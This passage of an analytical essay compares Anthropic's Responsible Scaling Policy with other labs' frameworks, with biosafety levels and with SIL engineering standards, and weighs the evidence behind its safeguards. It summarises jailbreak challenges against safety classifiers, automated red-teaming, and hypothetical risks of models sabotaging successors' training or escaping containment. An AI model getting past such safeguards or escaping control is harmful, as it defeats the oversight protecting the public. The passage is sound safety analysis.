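| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that also advises on policy changes |
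| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; new rules on the scope and redaction of Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Before October 2024, a level described a whole model, so "ASL-3" implied a single package of precautions. The October 2024 change introduced separate thresholds. Under these, a model that could automate a junior researcher's work would need ASL-3 security but not necessarily ASL-3 deployment safeguards, because less of the danger comes from what customers ask it to do.

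Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and began to require an overall argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. The 2023 policy had called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own, but a year later Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3. If a model reached that level, Anthropic would test it further and prepare the stronger safeguards faster, rather than apply them automatically.

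### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tiers

Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and GovAI counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two tiers. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI applies the tiers to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Both companies revise these documents, so the definitions may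 have changed since.

For biological and chemical weapons, the triggers and consequences compare as follows:

| Tier | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons (version 3.4) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Anthropic maintains or improves its ASL-3 protections |
| OpenAI's High | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Sufficient safeguards before release |
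| OpenAI's Critical | Enabling experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or completing the whole process without people | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A reviewed safety argument before general release, and stronger security for the weights |

OpenAI's High tier is close to Anthropic's threshold, and OpenAI has handled uncertainty the same way. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that tier. Google DeepMind's trigger is a little different because it is based on expected harm, which depends on how many people would misuse the model's help and with what result. The trigger therefore includes some of the reasoning about risk that the other two companies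 leave out of theirs.

Both companies also said their commitments could depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic made this concern about competitors central to its policy a year later.

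### Version 3.0 and the implied commitment to pause

Version 3.0 lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to maintain whatever its competitors do separately from those it believes the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low. Both lists address the risk of models helping people with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections against this risk. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it.

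Anthropic's plans differ more from the recommendations for the industry when a model's abilities are more dangerous. For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection. The industry recommendation would probably require security that can withstand state-backed thieves.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0. It argues that it faces a collective-action problem because the total risk from AI depends on every frontier developer. If one developer paused while the rest carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.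 The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument is strongest for misuse, because someone refused by one model can use another. It is weaker for dangers inside a company, such as a model that sabotages the training of its successors. A pause would remove that danger at the company that paused, even if it persisted or grew elsewhere. The argument also assumes that competitors would not change their behavior in response to a pause.

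The old commitment was less firm than it sounded. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", according to GovAI, which concludes that all the commitments were conditional in principle. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards than before and will strengthen them if other developers strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

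Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Two apply once Anthropic has, or in one case is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A third promise applies more widely. If one competitor introduces a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

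### GovAI's criticisms and its change of mind

GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI argues that, under the old commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and it might have moved others to act. GovAI thinks a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk but justifies the release will not have the same effect.

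GovAI also expects some damage to trust, because many people had understood the pause commitment as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. If the problem is collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation. GovAI thinks Anthropic could also have made more unilateral commitments with little sacrifice, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a requirement for board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

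GovAI viewed the change more favourably on closer reading. It had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so less was lost by dropping the commitment to pause than it first appeared. GovAI compares three options. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and honoured it, the company would have fallen behind. If it had kept the commitment but used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down the risk that its own models added. GovAI prefers the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly and replace it with other measures. Anthropic had itself argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

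GovAI considers the new measures significant. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it has decided to proceed and covers some models it uses only internally. A separate roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals against which the public can judge Anthropic's progress. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards. GovAI still worries that most of this is self-reporting.

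### A threshold met in November 2026

One threshold in Anthropic's revised policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself. Anthropic considers it met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in effective scale, a year at double the rate would bring about an 81-fold improvement. Reaching that rate only by hiring more people or buying more chips would not count.

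On 10 November 2026, in documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees a good reason to count expectations, because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time test results show it. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for readers to check its conclusion.

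The closest equivalent in the 2025 policy was AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security, intended to stop thieves working for a state. Version 3.4 only recommends that the industry adopt security of that strength. At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' tendencies systematically, improve the testing of its safeguards, and prepare Risk Reports with outside review.

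Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models later that month so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), though it presented the pause as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, its chief executive, still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he was now convinced that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. As GovAI had asked in the spring, he also proposed legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such limits would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would remove its main reason for not making the promise alone.

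## How close is the comparison with biosafety levels?

Anthropic took the name and general structure of its AI safety levels from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. According to its 2023 policy, it did so because it wanted precautions that became stricter as models became more dangerous, and that made powerful models usable rather than prohibiting them. Laboratories similarly let scientists study anthrax under conditions that keep the risk acceptable. But laboratories choose a level less mechanically than a scale from 1 to 4 suggests.

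### What the four levels require

Biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a manual that two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), first published in 1984. The foreword to the sixth edition describes the manual as advisory but acknowledges that some people use it as regulation. Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more, according to the biosafety association ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021).

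| Level | Agents it suits | Main requirements it adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Training, gloves, handwashing, no food or drink, decontamination of surfaces and waste |
| BSL-2 | Agents associated with human disease that pose a moderate risk | Limited access, a health programme for staff, safety cabinets for work that could cause splashes or aerosols |
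| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | All work with infectious material in a cabinet, two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows into the room |
| BSL-4 | Exotic agents that often kill and have no vaccine or treatment | Air-supplied full-body suits, airlocks, a sealed room, a shower on the way out |

An aerosol is a mist of particles fine enough to breathe in, and a safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that keeps these particles away from the worker. The levels cover work practices and maintenance as well as equipment. Vanderbilt University's *Additional Practices & Facility Requirements for BSL-2 Activities* (2025) prescribes no particular ventilation for the room but requires the cabinets to be certified at least once a year.

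### How a laboratory arrives at a level

Biologists grade the microbe separately, by risk group. In the NIH version, group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents rarely cause serious disease, and treatment or prevention is often available. Agents in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease, which doctors may be able to treat or prevent for group 3 but usually can't for group 4. BMBL's *Biological Risk Assessment* warns against assigning a group 3 agent to a BSL-3 laboratory just because the numbers match, since the groups "correlate with but do not equate to" the levels.

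The comparison leaves out the work planned with the agent, which also helps determine a biosafety level. In the procedure that New York State's Wadsworth Center teaches, staff evaluate the agent to get an initial level, then examine what they plan to do with it before setting the final level. At Dartmouth (2024), the scientist in charge of a laboratory proposes a level and the college's biosafety committee makes the final decision.

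Anthrax shows how much the second step matters. In BMBL's *Agent Summary Statements*, CDC and NIH recommend BSL-2 for starting a culture from a patient's sample, but BSL-3 for production quantities, high concentrations, suspicious powders and anything likely to put the bacteria into the air. For whooping cough, BSL-2 is enough for everything except production. Brucella, a bacterium that people catch from livestock, needs BSL-2 for routine patient samples, BSL-3 for cultures, and BSL-3's animal equivalent for experiments on infected animals.

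Aerosols get attention because nobody notices them. Needle sticks, splashes, swallowed material and animal bites are easy to detect, but according to BMBL they account for less than 20% of reported laboratory infections. The amount of aerosol also depends heavily on technique. A sonic homogeniser, which breaks up cells with sound, produces about 200 times as much aerosol with the most air bubbling through it as with the least.

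A biosafety level therefore accounts for something like exposure, since a larger volume or a procedure that produces more mist gives the same bacterium more chances to infect someone. It also accounts for whether a vaccine or treatment could limit the harm. These roughly correspond to the factors carmakers rate when they derive an ASIL. Biosafety levels seem to be decided more like ASILs than like the AI levels named after them.

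### Why the World Health Organization loosened the link

Earlier editions of the World Health Organization's (WHO) laboratory manual presented risk groups alongside biosafety levels. In its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual, Fourth Edition* (2020), WHO concedes that this led to the "misconception" that a pathogen's risk group directly determines the biosafety level. It points out that a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

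The new manual has three sets of precautions: core requirements for all work, heightened control measures for riskier work, and maximum containment for very few projects. Staff choose among them by estimating how likely an exposure or release is and how bad it would be. Unless otherwise stated, WHO's examples assume an agent that spreads through the air, infects at a low dose and responds to treatment.

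| Procedure | Risk before precautions | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on a sputum sample in which the agent has been inactivated | Very low | Core |
| Preparing a sputum sample and viewing it under a microscope | Low | Core |
| Growing the agent on solid material to test antibiotics | Medium | Heightened, such as a respirator |
| Growing less than 50 ml to study the strain | High | Heightened, such as a safety cabinet |
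| Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | High | Heightened, such as a cabinet and a respirator |

WHO had practical reasons for the change. Risk depends on the skill of the staff as well as the agent and the procedure, and a review of recent laboratory infections found that human factors, rather than faulty equipment, had caused most of them. Most clinical and diagnostic work needs only the core requirements, so a poor country that builds a high-containment laboratory for every dangerous-sounding microbe wastes money it could spend on training. When it released the manual, WHO (2021) also explained that genetic tests had largely replaced the far riskier practice of growing microbes for diagnosis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people carried out rapid tests outside laboratories, while scientists who grew the same virus worked under heightened precautions.

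WHO accepts that, under its flexible approach, assessments and precautions may vary considerably between laboratories and countries. A visitor therefore learns less from hearing which precautions a laboratory uses than from hearing a fixed level. The American manual keeps its four levels, but ABSA International notes that the manual's new appendix on volumes above 10 litres concentrates on assessing the risk instead of prescribing requirements for four levels of containment.

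Anthropic's capability thresholds correspond to risk groups, and its ASLs to biosafety levels. Even after the company separated thresholds from ASLs in October 2024, crossing a threshold required a particular standard of safeguards, largely regardless of how people used the model. This resembles the fixed link between risk groups and biosafety levels that WHO had given up four years earlier.

### Known pathogens and untested models

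Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy is weak in one respect, because the highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist, while its own higher levels were for systems nobody had built. It compared writing the policy to "building the airplane while flying it". A laboratory can look up Marburg virus and prepare before a sample arrives, but a developer finds out what a model can do by training it, when the model is already on the company's computers. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for tests during training.

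Better prompting can also make an old model more capable, whereas anthrax stored in a freezer does not change. The policy allowed for this by counting an ability as present if further work costing less than 1% of the training budget could bring it out.

The contrast is weaker for new and altered microbes. WHO advises staff to handle all samples from an outbreak of unknown cause as potentially infectious. Agents closely related to those at BSL-4 also start at that level, according to Florida State University's *BSL-4*, and may move down once there is enough data. Anthropic followed a similar logic when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Genetic engineering puts biologists in a position even closer to an AI developer's, since several research teams have made microbes that unexpectedly turned out more virulent, according to BMBL.

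American policy now addresses such surprises. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work that makes an agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways, such as helping it spread or resist drugs, if the result could do significant harm to society. If a federally funded project unexpectedly looks as though it might fall under this ban, the scientist must halt it at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the policy as a move away from rules built around a limited list of pathogens and towards the potential consequences of research. The duty to halt resembles the pause that Anthropic's policy implied until February 2026, except that the scientist can't resume by adding better safeguards and must instead change the project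 so that it no longer produces the dangerous result.

Both fields also judge danger relative to what already exists outside the lab. WHO treats work on a disease absent from the local population as riskier than work on one already circulating there, because more people would be susceptible. Anthropic likewise said in 2023 that a model's level could fall if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. It made an exception for information available from other companies' language models. Otherwise each developer could cite the others' models to justify relaxing its own safeguards, and protection would weaken across the industry.

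### Theft, internal use and public release

Biosafety containment keeps a microbe inside a room, but developers usually build models for outsiders to use. Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by separating containment risks, which arise from merely possessing a powerful model, from deployment risks, which arise from its use. The biosafety analogy fits containment risks much better than deployment risks.

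The comparison works best for the theft of model weights. A thief can grow more of a stolen culture or make more copies of stolen weights, so the owner cannot get everything back in either case. WHO calls protection against theft and misuse biosecurity, and protection against accidents biosafety. Anthropic's security standard is therefore a biosecurity measure, although its name comes from biosafety. The theft of weights is also harder to notice in one respect, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas a laboratory that counts its vials may notice that one is missing.

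Models that a company uses only internally also fit the analogy fairly well, because the company knows who the users are, controls the computers and can stop the work. It could even follow WHO and set precautions by task. A model that only answers employees' questions has fewer ways to cause damage than the same model with permission to change the code that trains its successor. The analogy is weaker for escape, which Anthropic listed among its containment risks. A virus gets out when a filter leaks or a worker makes a mistake, but a model that can write software might find and exploit a flaw in the system containing it.

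The analogy mostly fails for public release. No biosafety level permits a laboratory to give live anthrax to customers, because doing so would end containment. A live vaccine is perhaps a closer comparison, since scientists weaken the microbe before releasing it, much as developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Weakened strains can still cause harm. BMBL records that 916 laboratory workers were exposed to a Brucella vaccine strain that can make people ill, after a sample sent to test laboratories' proficiency was mishandled. With a released model, there are also users who deliberately try to undo its training to refuse. A developer therefore has to argue that public release is safe on grounds that no biosafety level provides.

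### Committees and funders

Scientists also have to satisfy other people, including biosafety committees, which date from NIH's first guidelines on genetic engineering in 1976. According to BMBL, the manual of biosafety levels, an institution that receives any NIH money for genetic engineering research must follow the NIH guidelines in all such research, including projects funded by others. BMBL itself may be advisory, but institutions that don't follow the NIH guidelines risk losing their grants.

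The 2026 policy goes further. An institution that proposes work that could make an agent more dangerous needs a panel of at least five experts with no conflict of interest. A single independent body for the whole government then reviews the proposal, if possible within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work doesn't qualify. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue guidance for implementing the policy.

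Anthropic wrote its own AI safety levels and decides when a model needs them. Biosafety differs in this respect, but less than it may seem. WHO describes a biosafety committee as an independent review group that belongs to the institution and reports to its senior management, so members are often reviewing their colleagues' work. The American rules also depend heavily on federal funding. The U.S. Government only "strongly encourages" institutions without such funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get federal money later. A private laboratory that never wants federal money can ignore the warning, and an AI developer funded by customers and investors is in much the same position.

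## Does meeting a level show that the risk is low enough?

A plant that meets SIL 2 can claim to stay within a permitted rate of dangerous failure, but an AI developer that meets ASL-3 can't make the same claim, because ASL-3 sets no such rate. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels" but didn't put a number on "acceptable".

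The claim for a SIL therefore looks stronger. How much the number is worth depends on why the function might fail.

### Worn parts and design mistakes

Valves, relays and circuits corrode and wear out, so they fail at random times but at fairly steady rates. If 10,000 identical shutdown devices run for a year and 44 fail dangerously, the rate is 44 ÷ (10,000 × 8,760 hours), or about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Next year's devices will probably wear out in much the same way. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes such estimates as accepted practice for hardware, because engineers can draw on operating experience and industry databases.

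Software doesn't wear out, and Redmill (2000) points out in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that all its faults are systematic. Suppose the programmer of a shutdown program never considered that two alarms might arrive in the same second. The program then fails whenever they do. An engineer who knew about the fault would correct it. While the fault remains, the program looks unreliable at a plant where two alarms coincide twice a year and perfect at a plant where they never do, so its failure rate depends on the plant as much as on the program.

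Testing can support a modest claim about how rarely software fails. If a shutdown program passes about 30 realistic demands without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in ten, the limit for SIL 1. For software in continuous use, according to Habli and colleagues, testers can demonstrate failure rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour before release, but even SIL 1 requires a rate below 10⁻⁵. Many faults are also too rare for testers to find. Ladkin (2005) cites IBM's records from 1975 to 1980, in which a third of customers' reports of design errors concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years.

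IEC 61508 lets engineers treat the numerical target for a safety integrity level as met once they have followed the development methods it prescribes for that level.

### The objection to counting methods as proof

Redmill accepts the methods prescribed for each safety integrity level but argues that following them doesn't show that a system meets its target failure rate. In his view, the people who wrote the standard chose the methods by judging what would support a reasonable claim, and did not derive them from failure rates. A team can follow the methods perfectly and still miss the target, and a team that meets the target usually can't prove it.

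He borrows an example of the faulty reasoning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees. A customer asks for a SIL 3 system, the supplier follows the SIL 3 process, and the supplier concludes that it has built a SIL 3 system. The supplier can properly conclude only that it followed the process and produced the kind of evidence that SIL 3 calls for. In the lecture slides *Safety Integrity Levels*, Johnson calls the argument circular. Engineers use a recommended process because they can't measure the software's failure rate, but without that rate they can't easily tell whether the process works.

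Habli and colleagues describe an "inductive gap" between a good process and a low failure rate, which they explain by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. A failure rate describes chance in the world, such as which valve will stick next, while a careful process reduces engineers' ignorance about what they have built. That knowledge is valuable, but nobody knows how to convert hours of code review into failures per hour.

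Evidence that stricter processes produce more reliable software would narrow the gap. John McDermid, a software safety researcher whom Habli and colleagues quote, looked for such evidence in 2001 and concluded that the assumption that they do "seems questionable", though he did not consider his assessment conclusive. That year he and David Pumfrey also asked why engineers still disagreed about software safety. The standards of the time differed on how to set levels. According to Redmill, IEC 61508 based them on the risk reduction required, a guideline for British carmakers on how hard the car would be to control, and a British defence standard on both the severity and the probability of an accident. Someone once told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", a loose version of a rule that appeared only in the defence standard and applied only under strict conditions.

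Redmill also complains that suppliers advertise "a SIL 3 pump", and that people call some systems SIL 2 after only estimating a failure rate, without following the process for that level. iESM's *Application Note 9*, a guide to engineering safety management, repeats his warning that people often misunderstand and misuse safety integrity.

A function can also meet its SIL and still leave too much risk. A system that floods a room with a smothering agent may work in every fire, but it could kill the people inside if it goes off when there is no fire. Redmill found that most advice on SILs ignored hazards that the protection itself creates. He also describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing and took about an hour to restart. Quick recovery mattered a great deal there, but a SIL covers only reliability. British law also requires operators to reduce risk as far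 as is reasonably practicable, and engineers learn what is practicable while they design the system, after they have set the SIL.

### What a common minimum is worth

Redmill doesn't want to abolish SILs, although he thinks engineers could manage without them by working directly from the target failure rate. Even SIL 1 requires a quality system, repeatable and documented development, thorough testing, a record of decisions, and independent assessment. An inspector can check each of these. A supplier can't justify skipping the tests by arguing that its program is probably safe, and a buyer can hold two suppliers to the same requirements.

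This seems a good defence of the levels as a minimum, but it doesn't justify the number. Habli and colleagues would keep the methods and add an explicit argument about the product. The shutdown program's developers would have to supply a record of code reviews and also explain why the evidence shows that this program will close this valve, for instance because they have analysed every way the display software could delay the command.

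### From a list of controls to a required result

Anthropic's 2023 policy also listed particular controls for ASL-3, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with results it had to achieve, such as withstanding persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach more flexible and said that safety cases had inspired the company's way of judging whether safeguards were adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

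The same day, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3. Many of the security measures were already in place.

| Problem | Main safeguards in the October 2024 plans |
|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Classifiers that score the request, and the answer while the model is still writing it |
| Misuse that gets past the live classifiers | A cheap model that scans conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model |
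| New jailbreaks | Bug bounties, rapid patches, retrained classifiers, human reviewers for unclear cases |
| Legitimate users who need looser limits | Checks on who they are and what they want to do |
| Misuse of staff access | Temporary access to the weights, with a hardware key, a stated reason and approval |
| Malicious or faulty software | Only approved programs on staff computers, scans of outside code, automatic updates |
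| Intruders already in the network | Central logs, automatic alerts, decoy copies of the weights |
| Spying on the premises | Searches for intruders and listening devices |
| Unknown weaknesses | Simulated attacks by outside specialists |

An outsider with access could check each item on a list like this, but attackers can use methods the list doesn't cover. A required result comes closer to what people want from a safeguard, but it is harder to check, since someone must decide how persistent an attacker to allow for and how much testing is enough. IEC 61508 backs its numerical target with prescribed methods. Anthropic dropped the prescribed methods without having a numerical target, so its claim depends heavily on the evidence it can produce.

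A claim to meet a level also covers only some risks. Anthropic says the deployment measures it activated with Claude Opus 4 are aimed at certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meeting ASL-3 therefore shows little about whether the model would help someone break into a hospital's computers, much as a SIL for a train's speed control shows nothing about its doors.

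### The evidence for the ASL-3 safeguards

Most of the published evidence comes from people trying to get past the classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an early public challenge in which 339 participants held more than 300,000 exchanges with a protected model. Four teams passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on every level.

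A later system did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports more than 1,700 hours of testing in which no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The classifiers did this while refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But the result doesn't rule out attacks that work on some of the questions or produce less detailed answers.

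Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests by two government bodies. The company showed testers the classifiers' scores, which they could use to refine their attempts to get past the safeguards. If testers fail despite this help, their failure is stronger evidence that the safeguards work.

This testing is more like searching for software faults than measuring wear in valves. A jailbreak is a systematic failure, because a technique that gets past a classifier once will often do so again until the developer patches it. In a chemical plant, the conditions that trigger a design fault arise by accident, whereas attackers look for them on purpose and can share what they find. A probability of failure on demand is therefore of little use when an attacker chooses the demand, and test results depend on the testers' skill.

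In 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attacker with people, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). The company took eight challenges from its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, and ran them against three generations of the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons, giving 24 pairings. Each compared the automated system's result with the best human submission from programmes held between 20 April and 11 September. The automated system did better in 23 pairings and equally well in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the programmes had stayed open for weeks or months.

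When Anthropic published more detail in November, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reported that the system, called Anvil, is built on Claude. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a serious jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In a separate test, which looked for leaks of a model's hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial one after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200.

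The comparison suggests that the 430 hours of work for one serious jailbreak reflect the abilities of those particular testers more than the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic can use Anvil to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them, so the safeguards may well become stronger. The score of 23 out of 24 compares Anvil with people and isn't the share of attacks that succeed. The 24 pairings also overlap, since each challenge appears three times.

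The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the ASL-3 blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. This is the largest known gap in the ASL-3 safeguards, and no amount of attacking a classifier would have revealed it. It was an ordinary systematic failure, like a shutdown valve that passes every workshop test but is not connected to one of the pipes. Functional safety engineers look for such mistakes by checking the whole installation, and Anthropic's case for its safeguards needs the same kind of check.

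Some parts of the safeguards can be measured. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations for signs of misuse. It flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, the method would catch 780 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. These figures are useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire, but they measure agreement with another classifier, and Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

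### "Low" and "very low"

Anthropic collects its evidence in its Risk Reports. When it introduced them in February 2026, it wrote that they would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month makes its case about sabotage through numbered claims, including what to expect from the model given earlier models and training incentives, and what tests of its behaviour found.

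However, Anthropic gives its risk ratings in words. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that no category rose above "low", and that Anthropic had to raise its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap in its classifiers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another commentary, finds that the August report argues more formally about misalignment than about automated research or weapons.

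Other claims about safeguards are also qualitative. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards on its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A reader can't tell whether an expert would need a week or a year to do it.

Ratings such as "very low" and "low" would be easier to use if they came with numbers. Without them, a change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold. Numbers can also be added. Three separate "low" risks would total about three in 10,000 a year if "low" meant one in 10,000, which some people might accept, but about 3% a year if it meant one in 100, which hardly anyone would. A number could also be compared with a stated limit, as engineers do when they work out a SIL. Forecasters who give many numbers also build up a record that others can check.

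Safety engineers have sometimes preferred words to numbers. The carmakers' guideline that Redmill describes used terms from "reasonably possible" to "extremely improbable", because its writers didn't think anyone could measure low failure rates for software with confidence. But they linked each term to an integrity level, and each level to a set of development methods, so a developer who read "very remote" knew what work to do.

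A single figure for the risk could easily be falsely precise. To estimate the yearly risk of a catastrophe through misuse, Anthropic would have to estimate how many people will try, how many will get past the safeguards, how much the model's help will matter and how many will then succeed. Testers have partly measured the second of these. The rest would be judgement, and a figure such as 0.02% would make it look like data. However, a rating of "low" rests on the same judgement, which may still be wrong. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for automated research. A wide range, with reasons for each end, would probably be easier to defend than a single figure and more informative than an adjective.

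### How confident can a safety case be?

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument of this kind. They distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the claim itself. If one in twenty of a forecaster's predictions of a sunny day has turned out wrong, 95% is a fair measure of confidence in such a prediction. A developer could claim that "this model poses no cyber risk", but a weaker claim, that the probability of serious damage is below some limit, may deserve more confidence.

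Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0 to assess a seven-part fragment of an argument that a model lacks the ability to make cyberattacks worse. They combined the confidence in each part in two ways, first by multiplying the seven probabilities and then, more cautiously, by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100%. Either way, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% overall. The same arithmetic gives the other rows in the table below.

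| Confidence in each of seven parts | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

A person who feels 90% sure of each step may therefore have less than an even chance of being right about the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues suspect that developers would find 99.3% confidence very hard to reach, especially for steps that depend on future events. A complete safety case has many more than seven parts, which makes the problem worse. Even 95% confidence would be poor where an error could lead to a catastrophe.

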